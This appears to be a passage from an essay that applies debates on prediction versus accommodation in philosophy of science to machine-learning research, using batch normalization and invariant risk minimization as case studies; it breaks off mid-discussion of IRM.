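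In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) imagines a person who watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reads back the results, and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Most people would give that prediction a probability of about one half. A second person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Most people would then be very confident that the 100th is correct too.

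Let H be the hypothesis about all 100 tosses, E the first 99 results, and M_H the fact that the person's method produced H. Let O mean that the person had E to work with. Maher's claim is that

P(H | M_H, E, not-O) > P(H | M_H, E, O).

To prove it, he assumes that the method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance. A guesser would get all 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Suppose the second person initially has a one-in-a-trillion chance of having a reliable method. After 99 correct predictions, the odds that the method is reliable are about 10⁻¹² / (1.6 × 10⁻³⁰), or roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The first person would have matched the 99 results with or without a reliable method, so the match is not evidence either way about the method's reliability.

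The rest follows from a simple average. Write r for the probability, given everything we know, that the method is reliable, and δ for the probability of H if it is not. Then

P(H | everything we know) = r + δ(1 − r),

which rises with r as long as δ is below 1. The advantage disappears if we already know how reliable the method is. It can even reverse if the experimenter's decision to ask for a prediction gives away something about the last toss.

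Maher thinks that chemists reasoned in this way about Mendeleev. His table already had 62 elements, so one or two more should have made little difference if they counted only as ordinary data. Yet after chemists found gallium and scandium, two of the elements he had predicted, they expected to find the third, and the Royal Society gave him a medal four years before its discovery. Chemists had previously mocked the search for patterns among the elements, and one asked John Newlands, who had proposed an earlier scheme, whether he had tried alphabetical order. Douglas and Magnus are more cautious about the history, because Mendeleev's table also organized many known facts, and it is hard to tell whether this or the predictions impressed people more.

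If accuracies on different benchmarks tend to rise together, as they did in most of the data that Miller and colleagues studied, one general improvement could produce gains on ten benchmarks. Those gains would not be ten independent correct predictions.

In Marc Lange's variation on the example, the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people say that the 100th will continue the pattern. We now trust them about equally, even though one predicted the sequence and the other saw it. Lange concluded that prediction had only seemed to matter. An irregular sequence read off from the data looks like an arbitrary conjunction, a string of claims in which evidence for one is no evidence for the next. Successful prediction suggests that something connects the claims, but when the tosses alternate, we can already see the pattern.

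A theory of learning can turn into a set of unrelated claims if researchers add a separate assumption for every dataset on which its method fails. For example, evidence that shape bias helps with noisy images would not support the assumption that the method failed on blurred images because the paintings had too much detail.

### Evidence used to fix a parameter

Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher's account is best read as a less clear version of his own. On Worrall's account, how strongly a result supports a theory depends on whether the theory needed that evidence to get the result right.

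His favourite example is the wavelength of sodium light. In the nineteenth century, the general wave theory said that light from any source has some wavelength, but gave no reason for it to have a particular value. Physicists could find the value by shining the light through two narrow slits and measuring the pattern of bright and dark fringes on a screen. If d is the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen, and X the distance from the central fringe to the next one, then

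λ = dX / √(X² + D²).

Measuring X fixes the wavelength λ. With this value filled in, the theory fits the measured fringes, but only because the physicists used those fringes to choose it. The fringes are excellent evidence for the value if one already accepts the wave theory, but they give no reason to accept the theory itself. Worrall compares this with creationists who say that God put fossil-like patterns in the rocks. Anyone who already believes in a recent creation has good reason to add that detail, but the fossils don't support that belief.

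Evidence can support the core of a theory in two ways. First, a value fixed using one result can help the theory predict another. Once physicists have fixed the wavelength of light, for example, they can use it to predict the fringes from a single slit, and a correct prediction supports the wave theory. Second, a result can follow from the core with only natural assumptions. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, needed an extra circle of the right size and speed to reproduce this. In Copernicus's system, it happens whenever the faster Earth overtakes Mars. Astronomers had known about the backward motion for centuries, but Worrall still counts it as a genuine prediction of the Copernican theory. This also answers Musgrave's complaint, because whether a theory supplies a reason for some value depends on the theory, not on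 anyone's biography.

Training methods have many such parameters. Suppose a theory says that image classifiers fail because they rely on backgrounds, and researchers use it to derive a training penalty for that reliance. The theory doesn't say how large the penalty should be, so they try different sizes until accuracy on a benchmark peaks. The benchmark result then supports that size, assuming the theory is true. If the same penalty works on very different images with no further adjustment, that result begins to support the theory itself.

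In *Fitting your theory to the facts*, Howson (1990) rejects the idea that evidence never supports a theory that was built to fit it. If someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and uses the share of black tickets to estimate the proportion in the urn, the draws both produce the estimate and strongly support it. Worrall agrees but points out that the draws support the estimate only if we assume that the urn's contents stay fixed, and they do not support that assumption.

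Howson also explains the apparent advantage of prediction without giving prediction any special value. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 0.2. One implies the result. The other has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which implies the result, so the version with that value starts at 0.02. If the result had a probability of 0.4, observing it multiplies both probabilities by 1/0.4 = 2.5. The first theory's probability rises to 0.5, and that of the fitted version of the second rises to 0.05. The fitted version ends up lower because it started lower, much as Keynes had suggested.

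This seems correct, but it may not help someone reading a paper on a new training method much, because the calculation requires a list of every adjustable choice and papers rarely include one. Knowing that the researchers fixed the method in advance is a rough substitute.

### Severe tests and overfitting

Mayo thinks the argument about novelty is really about severity. A test of a hypothesis is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed had it been false. Novel evidence often provides a severe test, but not always, and evidence that isn't novel can provide one too.

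To show this, she calculates the average score of her logic students on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and gets 1121. The hypothesis that their average is 1121 was bound to fit the scores, since she built it from them. But the calculation would not have produced that hypothesis if it were false, because a different average would have given a different number. She contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later behaviour. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so a hypothesis based on the strongest of them would have fit the data even if it were false.

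Worrall replies that adding up scores isn't a test of anything. He gives the example of sodium light. Once the wavelength had been fitted to the fringes, that version of the wave theory was certain to match them even if light were not a wave. Mayo's standard should therefore count the fringes as a poor test of that version, although they are very good evidence for the wavelength if one accepts the wave theory. Worrall's distinction handles this case better. Mayo's standard is more helpful with large searches, because applying it means working out what the search would have turned up if there had been nothing to find.

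*Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (2013) argues that severe tests of high-level theories are impossible. A broad theory of learning is certainly hard to test severely, because nobody can list every alternative to it. Working out how likely the observed gain would be if a method did nothing is much easier. Severe tests therefore seem more practical for the claim that a method works than for the general theory behind it.

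Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a different account in 2004, based on overfitting. Data contain random errors, and a very flexible curve can follow the errors as well as the pattern, which makes it worse at predicting new data. They used a measure introduced by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family of curves M will predict:

log P(data | L(M)) − k.

L(M) is the best-fitting curve in the family, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The score rises as the fit improves and falls with each extra parameter.

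In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but it adds nothing once we can see both theories and calculate their scores. Douglas and Magnus object that this covers only the step from noisy data to a pattern, such as the true curve behind a set of points, and not the step from the pattern to an explanation of it.

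In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a network does much better on its training data than on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) distinguishes this from a second sense, in which a simpler model would have done better on new data, and connects both senses to the debate about accommodation. It agrees with Howson that fitting the data closely is a problem only in special cases. The researchers who design a method can also overfit, by choosing variants, settings and stopping times that happen to suit one benchmark. These choices play the role of k, but a count of the network's weights does not include them.

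### An advantage for accommodation

Successful predictions can also be suspect, because an experimenter who knows which result is wanted may adjust the data to fit the theory. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that if a theorist designed a hypothesis to fit existing data, nobody is likely to have manipulated or invented those data to support the hypothesis. The data are therefore more likely to be accurate, which gives the hypothesis more support.

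Dellsén doesn't deny that prediction has its own advantages. The advantages of prediction and accommodation can both be present in the same case, and which is larger depends on the case. He thinks the advantage of accommodation matters most in politically contested fields such as climate science, where critics accuse researchers of manipulating data. If modellers tuned a climate model to match an existing record, critics can't reasonably say that someone faked the record to fit the model.

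A similar worry applies to training experiments even without fraud. Researchers who have derived a method want it to beat the baseline, so they may search harder for bugs when it loses than when it wins, or spend much longer tuning it than tuning the baseline. A published failure that an unconnected group found years earlier doesn't have this particular bias. Publishing the plan and the tuning budget before the experiment, and letting someone else run the baseline, would reduce the problem while keeping the benefits of prediction.

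Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts a theory to fit it, then publicly "predicts" the same result. Most people feel that this scientist has claimed more support than the theory deserves. Researchers can do the same with a training method by trying it on a dataset, revising it, then writing the paper as though they had expected the result.

### From success to truth

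Philosophers have made a much larger claim for successful predictions in the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Later versions rely only on novel success, because a theory built to match certain data could fit them without being even approximately true.

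In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of false theories that had once been successful, including the phlogiston theory of burning, the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and the theory that light travels through an ether, a medium filling all of space. Some of these theories had made new predictions that turned out to be correct. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of diffraction, the bending of light around obstacles, to the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. This seemed absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel thought of light as a wave in an elastic ether, which physicists later concluded does not exist.

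Many realists now defend only the parts of a theory that produced its novel predictions. On this view, the bright spot confirmed the claim that light spreads and interferes as waves do, which later physics kept, but gave no support to the ether. It is hard to tell which parts of a theory produced a prediction. Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and duhemian realism*, points out that Poisson and Fresnel derived the spot in two different ways, and uses the details to question whether only the indispensable parts deserve belief. Leconte concludes that success shows some part of the theory to be true without showing which. Critics also offer counterexamples, claiming that false assumptions helped astronomers predict the position of Neptune and that Ptolemaic astronomy made novel predictions too. Worrall infers only that a theory with the right kind of success is probably "along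 the right lines".

The repainting of ImageNet looks rather like the bright spot. The method worked, but the edge-map experiments suggested that shape bias, which the theory was about, was not the reason.

Colin Howson raised a statistical objection to the no-miracles argument in *Hume's Problem* (2000), and P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender developed it in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004). The argument leaves out the base rate, which is the share of true theories among all those proposed. Suppose only one theory in a thousand is true, true theories always succeed, and false ones succeed 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 theories, 100 would be true and successful, while 999 would be false and successful. A successful theory would then have only about a 9% chance of being true, even though false theories rarely succeed. Magnus and Callender argued that nobody knows the base rate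 for science as a whole, so it is better to argue about particular theories on their own evidence.

Competition makes the problem worse. Syrjänen (2022) argues in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that when many people try many theories over a long period, some novel successes will occur whether or not the theories are true. Suppose 200 research groups each derive a method from a false theory, and each method has a 5% chance of improving results on an unfamiliar test. On average, ten groups will have a successful prediction to report. Even if each group was honest and tried only one method, readers who hear only about the successes will be misled.

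### Benchmark gains as predictions

Every training result is temporally novel in a trivial sense, because nobody knows how accurate a network will be until it is trained. A more useful question is whether the researchers used test accuracy to choose the method. If they tuned the method until accuracy on a public benchmark rose, they accommodated the benchmark.

An accommodated gain can still be evidence that a method works. By Mayo's standard, we should ask how large a gain the same search would have found if the method did nothing. If luck could explain one percentage point and the gain was ten, the method almost certainly works on that benchmark. But it may not work anywhere else, and we learn little from the gain about why it works.

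Suppose the researchers fix the method and all its settings, and then choose a new kind of shift to test it on. A gain on that shift is use-novel for the method. But if they try eight shifts and report only the one that showed a gain, they have used the results to select the shift. A familiar benchmark can also influence a method indirectly, because researchers read about what worked on it before they start designing, so a dataset collected after they fixed the method is better than an old one they say they didn't look at.

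Use-novelty also differs between the method and the theory. Researchers often build a theory to explain a known failure. The theory then accommodates that failure, but an improvement from a method derived from the theory may still be use-novel.

How much a fresh test helps depends on the rival explanations. In the earlier example, success raised the theory's probability from 0.2 to only 0.29. If the theory was false, success still had a probability of 0.5, with 0.4 coming from data augmentation and 0.1 from careful tuning. At best, a fresh test removes the 0.1 from tuning, which raises the likelihood ratio from 1.6 to 0.8/0.4 = 2 and brings the theory's probability to 0.33 instead of 0.29. The theory did predict the gain on the new shift, but so did the augmentation explanation, so the prediction wasn't comparatively novel.

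A result that is unlikely under augmentation would support the theory far more strongly. Suppose the result has a probability of 0.8 if the theory is true, 0.1 if augmentation is responsible, and 0 under the other alternatives. Its probability if the theory is false is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 16, and the theory's probability rises to 0.8.

One way to look for such a result is to predict where a method will fail. Ramé and colleagues derived that averaging weights would not help under correlation shift, which a rival theory that the method improves networks in every respect would not predict. Still, few specialized methods help with both kinds of shift, so a failure on one kind was not very surprising. A theory can also predict something that researchers have never seen and that its rivals give no reason to expect. For example, a theory of delayed generalization predicted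 "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize loses the ability when trained further on too little data.

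## Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Batch normalization makes training faster and more stable. Its inventors did not test it on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, so this case is about training speed rather than OOD accuracy. It is useful because other researchers later tested the proposed mediator, internal covariate shift, directly, which rarely happens. The method became standard in image recognition and is still in use, but those tests found little support for its original explanation.

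### The theory and the speed-up

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights of a network's earlier layers. Later layers get their inputs from these layers, so the distribution of those inputs changes even though the training data stay the same. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this internal covariate shift. They argued that the later layers are themselves a small learning system and have to keep readjusting as the distribution of their inputs changes. They also worried about sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive or negative inputs. If changes in earlier layers push a unit's input into one of these flat regions, its gradient almost vanishes and learning stalls.

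Their remedy was to standardize the input to each unit. For a batch of m examples with values x₁ to xₘ, the network computes

μ = (1/m) Σᵢ xᵢ and σ² = (1/m) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²,

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second line gives the values a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. In the third line, the network learns a scale γ and an offset β along with its other weights, so it can undo the standardization if that lowers the loss. After training, fixed averages replace μ and σ², so a prediction doesn't depend on which other examples are in the batch.

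The derivation is loose because the rest of the network receives y, not x̂, and the distribution of y still changes whenever training changes β or γ. Batch normalization makes the mean and variance of y depend on these two learned numbers instead of on all the earlier weights. Ioffe and Szegedy described it only as a step towards reducing the shift.

They tested it on ImageNet with Inception, a convolutional network from Google.

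| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With batch normalization, 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's headline figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row. That network also had no dropout, a weaker penalty on large weights, better shuffling of the data and several other changes. Batch normalization alone cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. Still, the higher learning rate is arguably part of batch normalization's benefit, because the same increase made the weights of the original Inception grow until they overflowed.

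The evidence about the mediator was much thinner. Ioffe and Szegedy plotted the inputs to one typical unit in a small digit-recognition network during training, and the inputs were steadier with batch normalization than without it. Batch normalization therefore affected the mediator, at least in that unit, but the plot can't show that this was why the network learned faster.

Their paper also contains a rival explanation. If W is a layer's weight matrix, u its input and a any positive number, then

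BN((aW)u) = BN(Wu).

With batch normalization, scaling up a layer's weights leaves its output unchanged and shrinks the gradient with respect to those weights by the same factor. Large weights therefore get small updates, which helps keep training stable at high learning rates. This would be true even if internal covariate shift did no harm, so the ImageNet results are consistent with both explanations.

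### Adding the instability back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalization made training much faster, as expected. But in their plots, the distributions of layer inputs looked almost as stable in the ordinary network as in the normalized one.

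The researchers then deliberately made the layer inputs unstable. At every training step, they drew a new offset between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scale factor between 1 and 1.25 for each unit. They applied these to the unit's normalized values, varying them slightly from example to example. As a result, the next layer received inputs with a different distribution at each step.

This blocks the mediator while keeping the rest of the method, so the theory predicts that much of the benefit will disappear. But the noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalization. Both did much better than the network without batch normalization, even though that network's layer inputs were visibly more stable than the noisy network's.

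When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the network without batch normalization, however, it could not train at all, so unstable inputs can evidently do great harm. A defender of the original theory could argue that batch normalization protected the noisy network, because each normalization layer recentres and rescales its inputs, while noise in an ordinary network can build up from layer to layer. This may well be right, but the theory that batch normalization makes networks tolerate shifting inputs is different from Ioffe and Szegedy's theory that it makes the inputs shift less.

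### A second definition of the shift

Perhaps the mean and variance of the inputs were the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a definition closer to the original worry, that a layer has to readjust when earlier layers change. Let G be the gradient for one layer's weights at a given step. Let G′ be the gradient for the same weights on the same batch, but computed after all the earlier layers have made their updates. The internal covariate shift of that layer is then

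‖G − G′‖₂.

A large value means that the layer is about to take a step that suited its old inputs and not its new ones.

By this measure, the VGG networks with batch normalization had about as much shift as those without it, and sometimes more. The difference was largest in a 25-layer linear network trained on artificial data, which had almost no shift throughout training until batch normalization was added, when G and G′ became nearly uncorrelated. The network still reached a far lower loss with batch normalization than without it.

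In the published reviews of *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), one reviewer objected to the change of definition. Ioffe and Szegedy meant changes in the input distribution, the reviewer pointed out, and batch normalization reduces those almost by construction. The reviewer therefore found it a bit strange to conclude from a different quantity that batch normalization doesn't reduce the shift. Another reviewer found the plots of input distributions too qualitative and wanted numbers for how fast the means and variances changed.

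Another weakness of the new measure is that it will show almost no shift in a network that is barely learning, because G and G′ are nearly the same if the earlier layers hardly move. *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) partly defends the old theory with a similar point. When gradients vanish, internal covariate shift disappears, but the network also stops learning. The paper concludes that training needs a controlled amount of shift rather than the least possible, and proposes a method for keeping it within bounds.

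This defence explains why less shift need not mean faster training, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless its defenders specify in advance how much shift is too much, they can reconcile the theory with almost any measurement. The defence also does little to explain the noise experiment, in which training was fast despite a large shift in the input distributions.

### The smoother landscape

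Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. On a smooth landscape, the loss and its gradient change slowly as the weights move, so the gradient at the current point is still a good guide some distance away. Training can therefore take larger steps.

To check this, they paused at points during training, moved various distances along the gradient, and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Both changed much less with batch normalization. Early in training, the gradient changed close to 100 times as much without it.

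They also proved a theorem about adding batch normalization to one layer. Let L be the loss without it and L̂ the loss with it. Let y be one unit's outputs over a batch of m examples, with standard deviation σ, and let ŷ be the standardized outputs. Then

‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖∇L‖² − (1/m)⟨1, ∇L⟩² − (1/m)⟨∇L, ŷ⟩²),

where the gradients are taken with respect to y, and ⟨1, ∇L⟩ is the sum of the entries of ∇L. The two subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the bound. If γ is no larger than σ, the loss is at most as steep as before. If γ is larger, the theorem allows it to be steeper, although the researchers report that σ tends to be large in practice. The theorem also compares two networks with identical weights at a single moment. Real networks with and without batch normalization soon have different weights, and it doesn't say which will then be on smoother ground.

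Santurkar and colleagues tested the smoothness theory less severely than the one it replaced. They manipulated the stability of the inputs and found that training speed hardly changed, but they only measured smoothness and never manipulated it separately from normalization. The closest they came was replacing the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These variants trained about as well as batch normalization and smoothed the landscape about as much, while making the input distributions less stable than in a network with no normalization. This is further strong evidence against the old theory but weaker evidence for the new one, because normalization and smoothness still occurred together every time. A harder test would be to roughen the landscape of a normalized network and see whether training slowed down, though it isn't obvious how to do this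 without disturbing everything else.

Later work cast doubt on the smoothing itself. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, studied gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step. In a simple bowl-shaped landscape with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. If a exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Cohen and colleagues found that in real networks the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. The learning rate therefore largely determines how sharply curved the landscape becomes. They also found no evidence that batch normalization made the landscape smoother along the path that training followed. Some of the disagreement may arise because the VGG networks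 in the earlier study learned from small random batches, for which the curvature doesn't settle at a fixed value.

Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms:

- Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, concluded from a series of experiments that batch normalization mainly makes larger learning rates possible, and that these speed up training. This is compatible with the smoothness theory, which offers a reason why larger rates would work.
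- Peng, Yu and Yu (2024), in *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond*, proved that convergence also benefits when the gradients from random batches are smaller and less variable. They showed that batch normalization has these effects with one common type of unit, the ReLU, but not with sigmoid units. They then derived a modified version, which raised the accuracy of sigmoid networks by more than 15% on average. That is a use-novel success for their theory, though it has the same weakness as the original one, since moving the normalization to a new position may help for other reasons.
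- *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm* deals with accuracy on new data instead of speed. Merely preventing explosive growth at the final layer raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 without batch normalization by 2.9% on ImageNet, which recovered a large part of the benefit.

Ten years after batch normalization was introduced, *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reported that there was still no consensus on how it speeds up training.

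### Networks without normalization

If networks can train just as well without normalization, then no effect unique to normalization can be necessary. In 2021, Andrew Brock and colleagues trained ResNets just as well without it by using careful starting weights, constraints on the weights during training, and a limit on the size of each gradient. But they made so many changes at once that it is hard to tell which of them replaced batch normalization.

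Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, found a much simpler replacement for transformers, the architecture of most large language models. Transformers usually have layer normalization, which standardizes the values within each token (a word or piece of a word, or a patch of an image) instead of across a batch. The researchers plotted the outputs of these layers against their inputs and often saw an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part, while the layer squashed the few extreme ones. They therefore replaced each normalization layer with a function of the same shape, Dynamic Tanh:

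DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β.

α, γ and β are learned, and tanh lies between −1 and 1. The function acts on each value separately and doesn't compute a mean or a variance. A vision transformer scored 82.5% on ImageNet with this function and 82.3% with layer normalization. In LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the final training loss was within 0.01 of that of the normalized versions, although the starting value of α needed some tuning.

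This counts against any theory on which a network must standardize its layer inputs to train well. A looser version of the covariate-shift theory could still be true, because tanh limits how far the next layer's inputs can drift. Zhu and colleagues also found that α closely tracked one divided by the standard deviation of the inputs, so the network had learned to do part of what normalization does. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from a common form of normalization using a simplifying step. It is also unclear whether the smoothness theory can explain why Dynamic Tanh works. Dynamic Tanh may smooth the landscape, but the 2018 theorems don't imply that it does, because they assume standardization over a batch.

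None of this transfers directly to batch normalization. In preliminary experiments, Dynamic Tanh struggled to replace it in ResNets.

The squashing does seem to matter. When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh and kept α, training collapsed partway through. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested many other functions and found that training failed with those that grew too quickly for large inputs. Their best function, based on the error function from statistics, reached 82.8% on ImageNet. They also found that functions centred on zero worked better, and suggested that centring might reduce internal covariate shift. But the off-centre functions they tested had a constant offset, which doesn't change during training, so the result is little evidence about shift.

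Most of these results fit the idea that normalization keeps the size of a network's internal values under control. That idea is vague, however, and a simple version of it, that controlling the size at the start of training is enough, is wrong. Fixup and SkipInit control the size by adjusting the network at the start of training. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a vision transformer scored 82.3% with layer normalization, but only 77.2% with Fixup and 74.1% with SkipInit.

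A network may not need to squash extreme values throughout training. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) started with ordinary normalization and gradually turned the normalization layers inside the network into fixed linear functions, which cannot squash extreme values. The loss rose only slightly. The last normalization layer had a separate role. It fixed the scale of the values from which the network computes its output. They could remove this layer too by adding a term to the loss that held the scale at a target.

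## Invariant risk minimization and the features networks learn

Batch normalization brought a large and lasting benefit, but its inventors derived it only loosely from their theory. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was designed for out-of-distribution data. Its inventors wrote out most of the argument from theory to method, but its benefits have been hard to find except in tests built to suit it.

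### Predicting from causes

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts, so a network can do well by learning to label green backgrounds as cows, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows varies, which is a sign that it may not hold elsewhere, while the link between an animal's shape and its name stays the same. Researchers normally pool and shuffle their data, which removes this clue.

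Arjovsky and colleagues call each source of data, such as a country, an environment. Their theory is that networks fail in new environments because they learn correlations that change from one environment to the next. A predictor based only on the causes of the label should keep working, as long as those causes produce the label in the same way.

They give a small example in which X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

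X₁ ← N(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + N(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

Here N(0, σ²) is random noise with variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is

Ŷ = [1/(σ² + 1)]·X₁ + [σ²/(σ² + 1)]·X₂,

so the weight on X₂ should be 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is Ŷ = X₁ in both.

Ordinary training (ERM) on equal amounts of data from each environment gives a prediction rule of roughly 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂. Its mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for the causal rule, so anyone who looks only at training error will prefer the ERM rule. But if something in a new environment sets X₂ to 1,000, ERM's prediction will be off by more than 900, while the causal rule will work as well as before.

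### From the idea to a training penalty

Nobody can list the causes of a label among the pixels of a photograph, so the network has to find suitable variables itself. Arjovsky and colleagues split it into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

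subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

The second line requires a single classifier to be the best possible in every environment. A representation that included grass would not meet this requirement, because the best classifier for the second country would rely on grass more than the best one for the first.

This is a two-level problem, since checking a single candidate for Φ means solving another optimization problem in each environment. The researchers therefore simplified it. They replaced the strict requirement with a penalty for violating it. They also noticed that Φ can absorb changes to the classifier, so they fixed w at the number 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. The result is the practical method, IRMv1:

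minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures whether multiplying all the network's outputs by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in that environment. Suppose a feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A network that relies on it with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so rescaling would lower the loss in both, and the network is penalized in both. If it relies instead on a feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, it can be 75% confident and avoid the penalty.

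Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear representation is invariant across all environments if it is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments. The number of training environments the theorem requires can grow with the size of the representation. The researchers tried to extend the proof to nonlinear networks, the kind used in practice, but could not.

### Colored MNIST

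Their main test with neural networks was Colored MNIST, the set of red and green handwritten digits. The network has to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers labelled each image correctly, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. During training, colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does.

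| Predictor | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

No predictor that ignores colour can exceed 75% accuracy, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. IRM came within about six points of the greyscale network without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. The researchers also looked at the mediator. For a given network output, each label should have the same probability in every environment. These probabilities were much closer across environments with IRM than with ERM, except at extreme outputs.

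This is good evidence that the penalty can stop a nonlinear network from relying on a varying correlation, which had not been certain, but weak evidence that such correlations are why networks fail on real data. The researchers built the correlation into the dataset and set the label noise so that colour would predict the training labels better than shape. If IRM can stop a network from relying on a planted correlation, it will succeed on Colored MNIST whether or not real photographs contain anything similar, so the likelihood ratio for the general theory is close to 1.

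The result doesn't favor IRM's version of invariance over others either. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods that match each class's features across environments could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well. Such matching works here because the digits and label proportions don't change between environments.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the objective finds the right predictor. In their model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two sets of hidden features:

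z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

The invariant features z_c have the same relation to the label in every environment. The mean and variance of the environmental features z_e depend on the environment. The network receives only a mixture of the two, x = f(z_c, z_e). It gets unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective and not to a small sample.

If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of environmental features, d_e. Otherwise it relies on environmental features, because one can generally find a weighted combination of them that has the same relation to the label in every training environment, and the penalty doesn't rule it out. Some predictors that use only environmental features have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so minimizing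 the loss favours them.

Colored MNIST has two training environments and one environmental feature, colour. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the network is nonlinear, but the dataset has more environments than environmental features, which favours invariant risk minimization. A real photograph could have thousands of environmental features, and few datasets have thousands of environments.

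Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a flexible nonlinear network can satisfy the penalized objective nearly perfectly while acting almost exactly like the ideal predictor near the training environments and like the ERM predictor almost everywhere else. Its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse in a sufficiently different test environment. The same results hold for several methods other researchers had proposed as improvements on IRM.

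### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, that invariant risk minimization can fail with only two bits of input. The label is +1 or −1. The first bit represents the digit's shape and matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second bit represents colour and matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 10% at test time. The loss is half the squared error.

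Two numbers specify each predictor: its output when shape and colour both point to +1, and its output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. Reversing both bits just reverses the output's sign. The last row shows the simplified version of IRM with its penalty held at exactly zero, which IRMv1 approximates.

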